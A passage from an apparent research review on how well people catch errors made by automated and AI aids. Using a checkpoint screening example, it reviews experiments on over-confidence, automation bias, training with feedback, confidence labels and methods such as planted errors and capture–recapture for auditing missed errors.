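The teachers then gave their own mark. The researchers measured the distance between that mark and the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap.

| Mark the teacher saw | Fair mark | Average gap when the mark came from a colleague | Average gap when it came from an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
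| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger with the AI label, a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

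The gaps were large whatever the label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have had a gap of 3, so average gaps of 1.4 to 1.9 suggest that teachers often left much of the error uncorrected, even though the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out. Some may have skimmed the exercise, since the median time for the whole survey was about seven minutes. Others may have seen that the mark was wrong but still given one close to it.

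This matters for step 2 of the hypothesis, which assumes that people catch most easy errors. An error that is easy to notice can still go uncorrected if the person defers to whoever made it. An operator who defers remembers catching fewer errors, and so has less reason to become over-confident. Goulas and colleagues conclude that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to detect subtle ones. That follows if the teachers failed to notice the errors, but not if they noticed them and deferred. The researchers did not ask the teachers whether they thought the given mark was wrong.

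#### Why teachers might defer to an AI

After grading, the teachers rated the colleague or AI on qualities such as ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. They estimated these shares separately, so they add up to more than 100%. According to this analysis, teachers left harsh marks closer to 5 because the AI label made the marker seem more competent.

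But this is hard to reconcile with another result. Teachers rated the human marker as more able than the AI for both harsh and lenient marks, although the difference was smaller for harsh ones. They also gave these ratings after grading, so a teacher who had left a mark unchanged might have rated the marker more highly to justify that choice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the label affected the teachers' marks than of why it did.

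The effect for harsh marks was statistically significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or described themselves as technologically confident, but not among the others. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article about the research, describes younger, more qualified and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The paper's claims are more tentative because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

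If people who are confident with technology do defer more, their confidence might be leading them to misuse AI. However, someone can be comfortable with technology without believing they can tell when an AI is wrong. Each teacher also reviewed only one mark, so nobody could build up a record of catching errors during the experiment.

### Pilots' accounts of their own vigilance

Professionals who use automation every day do build up such a record. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) reports how 273 pilots at a large airline described their work with cockpit automation. Their comments suggest more suspicion than complacency. One pilot wrote that he treats the automation like a student pilot, and another always assumes it will fail to level off at the chosen altitude. Many cross-check its settings, say each change of mode aloud or ask the other pilot to confirm an entry. About 85% said they fly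 by hand as much as weather and fatigue allow, while 6% switch the automation on as soon as possible after take-off.

Pilots also said they were particularly watchful when the automation changed modes, because they had often seen errors then. This is an example of what Lee and See call specificity, and it suggests that experience of errors can make people more careful. The officer might likewise examine every hair dryer more closely after seeing the program mistake one for a weapon.

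If pilots mostly notice errors that occur during mode changes, they may overlook a subtle failure in level flight. The survey can't show whether the pilots were rightly cautious or over-confident in a routine, because nobody counted the errors they caught or missed.

Self-reports can show what pilots believe about automation and what they think they do about it, but they are weaker evidence of what happens in the cockpit. A senior pilot who checks other pilots' flying wrote that most of those he flies with do not back up the automation with basic instrument data. Another complained that his co-pilots rely on automation too much. The pilots who described their own careful habits may have been unusually careful, or may have judged themselves more generously than a colleague would.

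### ChatGPT users and difficult problems

Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, compared users' confidence with the answers to actual problems. They questioned 23 students, staff and others from several countries at one German university campus. All used ChatGPT, and nearly all used AI every day. This was the third round of a pilot study, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

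Participants first said whether they could verify an AI's answers to problems of different difficulty. For simple problems, 19 of 22 people (86.4%) said they could. The share fell to 68.2% for difficult problems and 59.1% (13 people) for complex ones. Participants then faced four specific problems, and those who had asked ChatGPT said whether they believed its answer was right.

| Problem | Believed the answer was right (ChatGPT users) | Answered correctly (everyone who attempted it) | Difference |
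|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of 150 | 100% | 95.2% | 4.8 points |
| Identifying a right-angled triangle | 93.8% | 81.0% | 12.8 points |
| Probability of two linked draws | 88.2% | 66.7% | 21.5 points |
| Choosing the most profitable production plan | 93.8% | 47.8% | 46.0 points |

For the last problem, Huemmer and colleagues report a much larger difference, 80.8 points. They calculated it from a correct-answer rate of 13.0%, but they counted 11 correct answers out of 23, which is 47.8%.

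On these figures, people seem to adjust for difficulty, but too little. They were less sure that they could verify answers to complex problems, yet those who used ChatGPT were about as likely to believe its answer to the hardest problem as to the triangle question. Over-confidence that grows with difficulty is also consistent with the hard–easy effect, so the pattern doesn't show that selective feedback caused it.

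A more basic weakness is that the comparison sets the beliefs of ChatGPT users against the correct answers of all participants. Either 12 or 14 people used ChatGPT on the last problem, depending on which of the study's counts is right, and all 11 correct answers could have come from them. With 12 users, that would be 91.7% correct, only about two points below the share who believed the answer. The true difference is probably larger, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it.

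The wrong answers to this problem show how a hard error can survive checking. Many participants chose to make 80 units of product A and 20 of product B, for a profit of 4,600. That plan meets every condition in the problem, so someone who checked only the conditions would find nothing wrong. The best plan was to make 100 units of A, for a profit of 5,000. To notice the error, a person had to compare the proposed plan with one that nobody had suggested.

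### Recognising AI-generated video

People judged themselves differently in a larger experiment. For *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 973 US adults in late 2025 to watch 18 short videos of everyday scenes and decide which were AI-generated, as half of them were. Participants worked without an automated aid, so the experiment tested how well they recognised AI output, not how well they decided when to accept an aid's advice.

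Before watching, people expected to get 62% of the videos right on average, and they scored 62.5%. Their certainty about individual videos, 63.7%, was also close to their accuracy. But they overrated themselves compared with others. On average, they placed themselves at about the 63rd percentile of American adults, roughly 13 points above their actual rank among the participants.

The accurate average estimate is mild evidence against the hypothesis. In daily life, people spot crude AI videos and seldom learn that a convincing one has fooled them, so their record resembles the officer's. If such a record always made people over-confident, these participants should have overestimated their scores. News reports about convincing fakes may have made them cautious, or they may have guessed that researchers would choose difficult videos.

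The average prediction was accurate, but many people were too confident and many others not confident enough. The differences between predicted and actual scores had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, about twice what chance would produce over 18 videos if everyone had the same ability and predicted it correctly. The published figures imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between predicted and actual scores.

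Xue and colleagues also found more over-confidence among people who used generative AI more often and those who rated their own AI literacy higher. The link with literacy is partly a result of how it was measured. The questions focused on detecting AI content, so people who overrate that ability will tend to score high on both measures. The link with use is more relevant here, because frequent users have had more chances to notice AI mistakes. But people who already think they understand AI may use it more, and the researchers didn't ask how many mistakes participants had caught.

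## Experiments on training and feedback

Training could correct an operator's view of how well she catches errors, or distort it further. Suppose a trainee at the checkpoint practises on 20 errors by the program, all as obvious as the box around the hair dryer. She catches 19, and an instructor shows her the one she missed. Her feedback is complete, and 95% is accurate for the errors in the course. But at work, where 40% of the program's errors are hard, she will catch only 65%, and with the improved program only 35%. Because the course included no hard errors, it couldn't teach her that she tends to miss them.

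Trainees who see an aid fail might instead trust it less and check it more carefully. No known experiment has compared training on easy errors with training on hard ones. But researchers have tested the effects of letting trainees experience an aid's failures and of telling people how accurate their own judgements are.

### Practice with an aid that fails

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. Before ordering a repair, students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow readings and graphs, and the computer recorded which of these they opened.

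Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had already used this kind of simulation to test training in which the aid occasionally failed. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants in that study later followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had never experienced a failure were more inclined to accept diagnoses without checking them properly.

The 2012 study compared the effects of failures with those of correct advice. It divided 88 students into four groups of 22. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for two of the groups. Every group then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

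| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it (no earlier failure) | Followed it (one earlier failure) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The researchers had warned all the students that the aid could be wrong, so experiencing a failure had an effect that the warning alone did not have. However, the comparison is based on only 11 mistakes, and an exact test on these counts gives p = 0.049. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

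The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Trust fell sharply among students who saw the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but these students kept opening 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no early failure.

These results suggest that experiencing errors makes people careful, not over-confident. But the students had feedback that the checkpoint officer lacks. If they ordered the wrong repair, a warning light stayed red, so anyone who accepted the first wrong diagnosis found out. Manzey and colleagues do not report separate results for students who caught that error and students who missed it, so students may have become careful because they missed it. The researchers asked students how much they trusted the aid, but not how well they thought they could spot its errors.

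Both failures were wrong diagnoses, so the experiment did not test whether the benefit extends to other kinds of error. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 24 participants in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. During training, some participants experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later relied less on the alarm and overlooked fewer faults when it did not go off. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and followed wrong ones just as often.

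An officer who practises on weapons the program failed to box might likewise look harder at unboxed bags without becoming more sceptical of the boxes. If practice with one kind of error doesn't help with another, practice with easy errors may not help with hard ones either, though this study did not compare them.

People can also check an aid's output and still miss the error. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of the five could not correctly recall what they had seen. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 18 of 42 students with an aid accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings. The task was easy, since 13 of 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, but the aid's error was hard to notice. Students who had opened every reading may well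 have believed that they had verified the diagnosis, so training people to follow a checking routine could raise their confidence more than their detection rate.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to give an aid's advice too much weight. The 2012 experiment supports the conclusion about instructions, since a fifth of the students who received only a warning still followed the wrong diagnosis. Experiencing a failure seems to have reduced the bias without removing it.

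### Feedback on one's own accuracy

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tried to reduce people's over-confidence in themselves rather than change their opinion of the aid. They suspected that people neglect useful statistical aids because they overrate their own intuition, in which case people who become less over-confident should use the aid more.

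Participants played the role of a new lawyer who had to predict whether potential jurors would let terminally ill people end their own lives. The potential jurors were real people who had answered a US survey in 1993. Participants saw five facts about each one: age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and attitude to sex before marriage. They then predicted yes or no and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that the prediction was right. They could press a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. Sieck and Arkes told participants that the equation had been right for 77% of the people used to build it and might do slightly worse with new people. It was right for 74% of new people.

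In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors for practice and then 60 more as a test. Half of the students learned the right answer after each practice juror, and about half had access to the equation. The feedback made no significant difference to accuracy or confidence in the test. Students with the equation looked at it for fewer than half of the jurors and got 65% right, while those without it got about 61%. Average confidence was about 76%. Students could have got about 70% right by using only the juror's attitude to premarital sex.

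#### Estimates of when to override

After the test, Sieck and Arkes asked students how often they had been right when their answer differed from the equation's. There were only two possible answers, so one of the two had to be right each time. This question comes close to measuring confidence in one's own calibration, because it asks how good one's overrides were. Students given no feedback estimated 61% but were right 24% of the time. Those given feedback estimated 49% and were right 25% of the time.

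Feedback therefore lowered this estimate significantly, although it left confidence about individual jurors unchanged. Sieck and Arkes call the improvement a hollow victory because it came after the task had ended. It matters more for the over-confidence hypothesis, because step 5 concerns this kind of general belief. But the estimate was still twice the true figure. It was also partly a guess, because students had not looked at the equation for most of the jurors and couldn't always know when they had disagreed with it.

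The equation was wrong about a quarter of the time overall, and also about a quarter of the time when students disagreed with it. They would have done as well by choosing at random which of its answers to reject. If M is the share of a person's answers that match the equation, a is the equation's accuracy, and the disagreements are random, then

person's accuracy = Ma + (1 − M)(1 − a).

Students matched the equation 80% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 64%, almost exactly what they achieved.

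#### Making the feedback harder to ignore

All 148 paid participants in the second experiment received the right answers during practice and had access to the equation. Some also stopped after every 40 jurors to consider whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. After practice, some saw bar charts comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, including a separate chart for disagreements. Neither method reduced over-confidence.

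People who had stopped to reflect looked at the equation for about 44% of jurors in the test, instead of 28%, but they remained just as over-confident about their disagreements. Sieck and Arkes suggest that they may have got used to the equation because the question encouraged them to look at it often during practice. Some people who saw the charts may have decided that the practice jurors were unusually tricky, or that they themselves couldn't be such bad judges.

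The third experiment, with 75 students, made the charts harder to dismiss. After practising on 60 jurors, students in one group saw a chart of their confidence and accuracy. They then had to enter both figures from memory, say whether they were over-confident, and work out how far and in which direction to adjust. They could not continue until every answer was right. They received no feedback on individual jurors and saw the equation only in the test.

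| In the test | No feedback | Enhanced feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors for whom students looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Answers that matched the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Right answers | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Estimated accuracy when disagreeing with the equation | 61% | 54% |
| Actual accuracy when disagreeing with the equation | 25% | 20% |

Over-confidence fell from 10 points to 6, but only because accuracy rose. Sieck and Arkes had expected that confidence might not fall, because the confidence figures displayed with the equation averaged about 75% and people who looked at them might adopt similar ones. To show that the exercise itself lowers confidence, they ran it separately without the equation. Average confidence was 71.1% with the exercise and 74.6% without it, a difference that was significant only in a one-sided test.

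They plausibly conclude that reducing over-confidence made people use the equation more, but the students did not become better at choosing when to use it. Given how often each group agreed with the equation, the formula for random disagreement predicts accuracies of 63% and 68%, so copying the equation more often accounts for the whole improvement. When they disagreed with the equation, students who had done the exercise still overestimated their accuracy by 34 points, compared with 36 points in the other group. The exercise had corrected their confidence in judging jurors unaided, not the belief in step 5.

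#### Repeating the same judgements

A more recent experiment also found over-confidence among people who received full feedback. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people 40 videos, half of them deepfakes, and told them after each judgement whether the video was real. The participants then judged the same 40 videos again. They did this with videos from one dataset and later with videos from another.

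| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first round | 63.3% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy in the second round | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Confidence, rated after both rounds | 77.6% | 76.7% |
| Confidence minus average accuracy | 12.0 points | 12.8 points |

Feedback had surprisingly little effect, considering that participants had already seen the answers. They corrected only about half of their first-round errors and changed about a fifth of their right answers to wrong ones. Any improvement may have come from remembering particular videos, so it doesn't show that people would do better with new ones.

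Hashmi and colleagues warn that they measured confidence only once per dataset, after both rounds, so they cannot tell whether feedback changed it. If participants were thinking mainly of the second round, their over-confidence was smaller, at about 10 and 9 points. Participants worked without an AI aid, so the experiment measured their confidence in the task, not in knowing when to accept advice.

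#### Calibrating confidence before advice

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, measured both confidence and the use of advice. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. To measure how well confidence matched accuracy, the researchers sorted each participant's answers into bins by stated confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

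If someone is 60% sure of half their answers and gets 60% of those right, but is 90% sure of the other half and gets 70% right, their calibration error is 10 points.

In an initial study of 94 people, those with larger calibration errors made more mistakes both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. This correlation is weak evidence about reliance, because people who are bad at the task are likely to have larger calibration errors and to make more mistakes of both kinds.

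The researchers then tested three ways of improving calibration on 241 people who worked without AI. One group had to give reasons why their answers might be wrong, another bet on their answers, and a third practised on 20 cases with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. Giving reasons and receiving feedback both reduced calibration error, but betting did not significantly reduce it. People who received none of these interventions were worse calibrated than those who gave reasons or received feedback, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate.

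In the final study, 117 people made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and gave a final answer. Those who had practised with feedback were better calibrated and rejected correct advice less often (disuse), but they accepted wrong advice about as often as the others (misuse).

Even the reduction in under-reliance may have come from better skill at the task. Ma and colleagues counted a case as under-reliance whenever the AI was right and the person's final answer was wrong. The feedback group had practised on 20 cases with known answers, and their initial predictions were more accurate, so the AI had fewer errors to correct. The groups did not differ significantly on a stricter measure, accuracy in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

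When people disagreed with the AI, those who had received feedback more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide, but led to more errors when the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right. Such cases are common even with a well-calibrated AI. The test cases included ten on which the AI was about 60% confident and got six right, and ten on which it was about 90% confident and got nine right. Its confidence was therefore misleading in seven of these 20 cases, since it was hesitantly right in six and confidently wrong in one.

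### A training exercise with easy and hard errors

An exercise for the officer would need to show her which errors she misses. Suppose she reviews the program's output for 500 bags. The program is wrong about 100 of them, and 60 of these errors are easy to catch and 40 are hard. Before starting, she predicts that she will catch 90% of the errors. She then accepts or overrides each output without feedback. When she has finished, the instructor shows her the results.

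| Program's errors | Number | Caught | Detection rate | Her prediction minus the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 57 | 95% | −5 points |
| Hard | 40 | 8 | 20% | +70 points |
| All | 100 | 65 | 65% | +25 points |

If she saw only the overall figure, she might conclude that she catches about 65% of errors of any kind, which would still overestimate her detection rate on hard errors by 45 points. The separate rates also remain useful when the program changes, because she can calculate from them that her overall rate will drop to 35% once most of the easy errors are gone.

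The instructor has to decide in advance which errors are hard, for instance by how often other officers missed them. If the instructor sorted them by whether this officer missed them, the officer's detection rate on hard errors would be 0% by definition. The set also needs enough hard errors, because with only five, an officer who catches 20% on average would have about a one-in-four chance of catching two or more, and might conclude that she catches at least 40%.

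She could then enter the results from memory, as Sieck and Arkes required, and look again at the knives she missed. Testing her on a new set of bags, whose images she could not remember, would show whether her predictions had improved. None of the experiments described here tested such an exercise, so it is unknown whether people would apply the lesson at work.

### The risk of deferring too much

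An officer who learns that she misses 80% of hard errors may lose confidence in her overrides in general. The experiment by He and colleagues provides some sign of this. People who had underestimated themselves did worse after a tutorial that showed them their mistakes, though luck may explain the decline.

Deferring more to the equation helped the students who judged jurors, because it was more accurate than they were and their disagreements with it did not indicate when it was wrong. The officer's overrides of the original program are much more accurate, with 65 of 83 correct. If she never overrode it, her share of correct decisions would fall from 94.7% to 90%.

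Signal detection theory predicts the effect of training that changes her criterion without improving her sensitivity (d′), which is about 3.7 for easy errors and 1.2 for hard ones.

| Her response to the training | Easy errors caught (of 60) | Hard errors caught (of 40) | Correct outputs overridden (of 900) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 57 | 8 | 18 | 94.7% |
| She defers more | 52 | 3 | 5 | 95.1% |
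| She overrides more | 60 | 19 | 90 | 88.8% |
| She always defers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |

If she defers to the program slightly more, her overall accuracy rises a little, although she misses ten more of its errors. A supervisor who looked only at accuracy would think the training had worked. Whether it had would depend on how serious each kind of error is, and at a checkpoint, missing a weapon is far worse than opening a harmless bag.

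It is hard to predict which way she would change. People in the juror experiment followed the equation more when enhanced feedback showed them their own mistakes, but those in the life-support simulation checked the aid more after seeing it fail. The effect of feedback can also depend on the quality of the aid. With the strong alarm system, feedback brought the student inspectors in Berlin and Tel Aviv closer to their best achievable performance, but it made no difference with the weak one.

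When the officer misses a knife that the program also missed, she may blame only herself and then defer to the program on the images where it fails. The instructor can make this less likely by showing her the program's output beside the image, so that she sees that it drew no box around the knife. Practice at recognising knives turned edge-on would also help, because it would raise her sensitivity to the errors she now misses, which a change of criterion cannot do.

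## Measuring missed errors and designing oversight

A training exercise tests the officer on one set of images, when she knows she is being tested. Her employer also needs to know what share of the program's errors she catches on an ordinary shift, and can't get that figure from her memory or the program's log. The employer can estimate it by planting errors, re-checking bags she has cleared, or having a second officer review the same images. Like the officer's own record, any of these methods can mislead by counting mostly easy errors.

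### Planting known errors

Airports already test baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener judges the bag as usual, and the system then reveals that the weapon was fictional, whether or not the screener spotted it.

The same system could measure how well an officer catches the program's errors, but only if the employer knows what the program does with the fictional weapon. If the program draws a box around the weapon and the officer agrees, she has followed correct advice rather than caught an error.

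1. Collect images of weapons and harmless objects, and have other officers judge them, so that the difficulty ratings don't depend on the officer under test.
2. Run the images through the program and keep those it gets wrong.
3. Insert these at unpredictable times among real bags.
4. Count the officer's catches separately for easy and hard errors.
5. Weight the two detection rates by how common easy and hard errors are in the program's real output.

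Skipping the program and hiding its boxes would be quicker, but it would create errors the program rarely makes, such as missing a pistol that lies flat. Many of these errors would be easy to catch.

If the employer plants only easy errors, the officer catches 95% of them. The test would then seem to confirm the 95% rate her own record suggests, although her true rate is 65%. The planted mixture doesn't have to match the real one as long as the employer counts easy and hard errors separately. The employer could plant 50 of each and still get the right overall rate by weighting the easy and hard catch rates by 0.6 and 0.4.

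Measuring the lower rate precisely takes many hard errors. With 40, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points requires about 250 errors. The employer could reach 250 sooner by combining several officers' results, but would learn only their average rate.

Planted errors also affect how accurate the officer thinks she is, because she is told about every one she misses. Suppose the employer adds 40 planted errors to the 1,000 recommendations in the running example. If 24 are easy and 16 are hard, she catches 26 and learns of 14 misses. Her record then shows 91 catches and 17.5 known misses, so her apparent detection rate falls from 95% to 84%. If all 40 are easy, she catches 38 and her apparent rate stays at 95%, which her employer's test now seems to confirm.

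An officer who meets a planted weapon every few hours may look more carefully than one who rarely sees any. A short test would then overstate how well she does the rest of the year. An employer who plants errors all the time avoids this problem, because the officer is tested under her normal working conditions.

### Re-checking accepted outputs

Planted errors measure how well the officer catches mistakes that somebody thought to include. To find other mistakes, the employer can draw a random sample of the outputs she accepted and check them by a better method, such as opening the bags. Her estimated detection rate is then

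catches / [catches + (errors in the sample × accepted outputs / sample size)].

Suppose for simplicity that the officer in the running example never rejects correct advice. She then accepts 935 outputs, of which 35 are wrong. A sample of 100 contains 3.7 of these errors on average. If it contains four, the estimate is 65 / (65 + 4 × 9.35), or 63%.

A sample of this size can be badly misleading. About 2% of such samples contain none of the 35 errors, so the officer would appear to catch everything. About 95% contain between one and seven, giving estimated catch rates from 87% down to 50%. With a sample of 400, the range narrows to about 58–74%.

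The employer can find more errors for the same effort by sampling the bags that are likely to contain them. If 300 of the accepted bags have cluttered images and these contain 32 of the 35 missed errors, a sample of 100 cluttered bags will contain about 11. The employer must then scale up the results for cluttered and plain bags separately, since the sample no longer represents all the bags.

The checking method matters as much as the sample size. Suppose a colleague looks at the same X-ray images again instead of opening the bags, and is exactly as good as the officer at spotting each kind of error. Even if the colleague re-checked all 935 outputs, he would find only about 9 of the 35 errors, and the employer would conclude that the officer catches 88% of the program's errors. Sometimes there is no better method. Many chest conditions, for example, have no definitive test, so an audit measures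 agreement with another opinion.

### Comparing two reviewers

Even without a way to establish the truth, an employer can learn something about missed errors from how many of the same errors two reviewers catch. Ecologists use this idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. If a quarter are marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

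Suppose two officers review the same 1,000 outputs without seeing each other's decisions. The first catches n₁ errors, the second catches n₂, and m errors appear on both lists. If the officers' catches are independent, m/n₂ estimates the first officer's detection rate, and

estimated number of errors = n₁n₂ / m.

The table applies this to two officers who are equally good at catching each kind of error.

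| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Each officer's catches | 57 | 8 | 65 |
| Catches in common, on average | 54.15 | 1.6 | 55.75 |
| Estimated number | 60 | 40 | 75.8 |

Between them, the officers find 74.25 different errors. The pooled estimate implies that only about 1.5 remain, when the real number is 25.75. It also puts each officer's detection rate at 86% instead of 65%. The pooled estimate is too low because both officers catch nearly all the easy errors, so their lists overlap heavily. The formula uses this overlap to calculate a single detection rate for all errors, which is too high for the hard ones.

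If N is the true number of errors, D is the average detection rate, and V is the variance of the detection rate from one error to another, then the pooled estimate is approximately

N × D² / (D² + V).

The estimate is correct when all errors are equally hard to catch (V = 0), and becomes less accurate as the variation grows relative to the average. In the example, where D is 0.65 and V is 0.135, the estimate is 24% too low. With the improved program, which makes 10 easy errors and 40 hard ones, the pooled estimate is 28.8 instead of 50, or 42% too low. The better program therefore makes this check less reliable unless the employer estimates easy and hard errors separately.

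To separate them, the employer should classify the errors by a property of the image, such as the angle of the weapon or the clutter around it. It needs to classify only the errors that at least one officer found. It can't classify them by who caught them. Suppose it counted an error as easy if the first officer caught it. The second officer caught 55.75 of those 65 errors, so the formula would give 65 × 55.75 / 55.75, which is just the 65 the first officer caught. For the remaining errors, n₁ and m would both be zero and the formula would give no answer.

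Even then, the estimate for hard errors is unstable, because the two officers catch so few of the same ones. About one pair of officers in five would have no hard error in common, which makes the estimate infinite. If each officer caught eight hard errors, the estimate would be 32 with two in common and 64 with only one. The employer would have to combine many shifts or use more reviewers.

The program can also make the officers' mistakes more alike. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. If both officers see a bag without a box, both may be inclined to clear it, and their lists will overlap more than they would from eyesight alone. The employer can hide the program's output from the second officer and compare it with her findings afterwards. The share of the program's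 errors on her list that the first officer also caught still estimates the first officer's detection rate.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

Once an employer knows which errors get past its officers, it can try to make them easier to catch, for instance by showing the reasons for the aid's advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) with 131 students, who chose between two uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

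In half the missions, the display showed little more than the weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each of these, and how the aid had accounted for conditions such as rain. If the aid had overlooked the rain, its chart had no rain symbol, so a student could see the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

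| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations that students accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations that students rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The detailed display reduced disuse but had no detectable effect on misuse, even though it contained evidence of the aid's errors. Students also trusted the aid more and became more inclined to agree with it. An operator who feels better informed without catching more errors could become over-confident, though the researchers did not ask students how well they thought they could judge the aid.

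Nursing students and nurses also had trouble using such evidence. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely remote patients were to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. Badly wrong predictions sharply reduced it, even when the accompanying data did not support them.

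At the checkpoint, an explanation of why the program boxed a hair dryer might help the officer dismiss the box faster. An explanation seems less likely to help with the edge-on knife, because the program did not detect it and so has no output to explain. The program could instead mark the parts of the image that are hard for it to interpret, and the employer could test whether this raises the detection rate for hard errors or only the officer's confidence.

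### Showing the aid's confidence

An aid can also display a confidence level. In the vehicle experiment, about half the students saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers explained that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, which matched how often the aid was right.

The labels made no overall difference to how well students used the aid. Students responded to them, but the helpful and harmful effects cancelled out. They rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" but only 64% of those labelled "highly confident". Students who saw no labels rejected 73% of wrong recommendations. When a recommendation was correct, the "somewhat confident" label made students less likely to accept it (87% against 91%).

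The labels therefore made errors harder to catch when the aid was confidently wrong. The aid made 25 errors in every 100 missions, and only 5 were of this kind, so a student could catch most of the errors with the lower label and conclude that the labels worked well. An officer might reach the same conclusion if her program marked most of its mistakes as uncertain but not its mistake about the edge-on knife.

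Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice about icing. There, the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots did well to reject all of it. When low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, rejecting it all means losing more good advice than bad.

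Confidence labels do more harm when they are wrong. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. Its label was well calibrated on eight (high confidence when right or low when wrong), miscalibrated on seven (high when wrong or low when right), and medium on the other five.

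Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after well-calibrated advice and by only 2 points after miscalibrated advice. To measure automation bias, the researchers compared how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept the right one. This index was 0.14 with calibrated labels and 0.46 with miscalibrated ones. A similar index for keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice was 0.54 with calibrated labels and 6.29 with miscalibrated ones.

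Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when the labels were miscalibrated, because they were more likely to dismiss the advice and rated it as slightly less useful. A simpler explanation is that people followed high-confidence advice and ignored low-confidence advice. Miscalibrated labels always marked wrong advice as high-confidence and correct advice as low-confidence, so this habit alone would produce both biases. The index of automation bias was also 0.46 for all high-confidence advice, because the only wrong advice in that category had miscalibrated labels.

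The size of the effect is also uncertain. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to an aid's stated confidence, but weak evidence that they can tell when that confidence is misplaced. An employer should therefore check the labels separately on hard cases before showing them to operators, because easy cases could make the average calibration look excellent even if the labels are unreliable on hard ones.

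### Telling operators how often the aid is right

The employer can publish figures for the aid as a whole instead of labelling each recommendation. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three kinds of figure in *Not all information is equal*. The 60 participants whose data they analysed used a joystick to keep a swarm of simulated drones steady while a threat detector checked the drones' photographs for a person. Participants had to leave the steering display to check the photographs themselves. A person appeared in 30% of trials.

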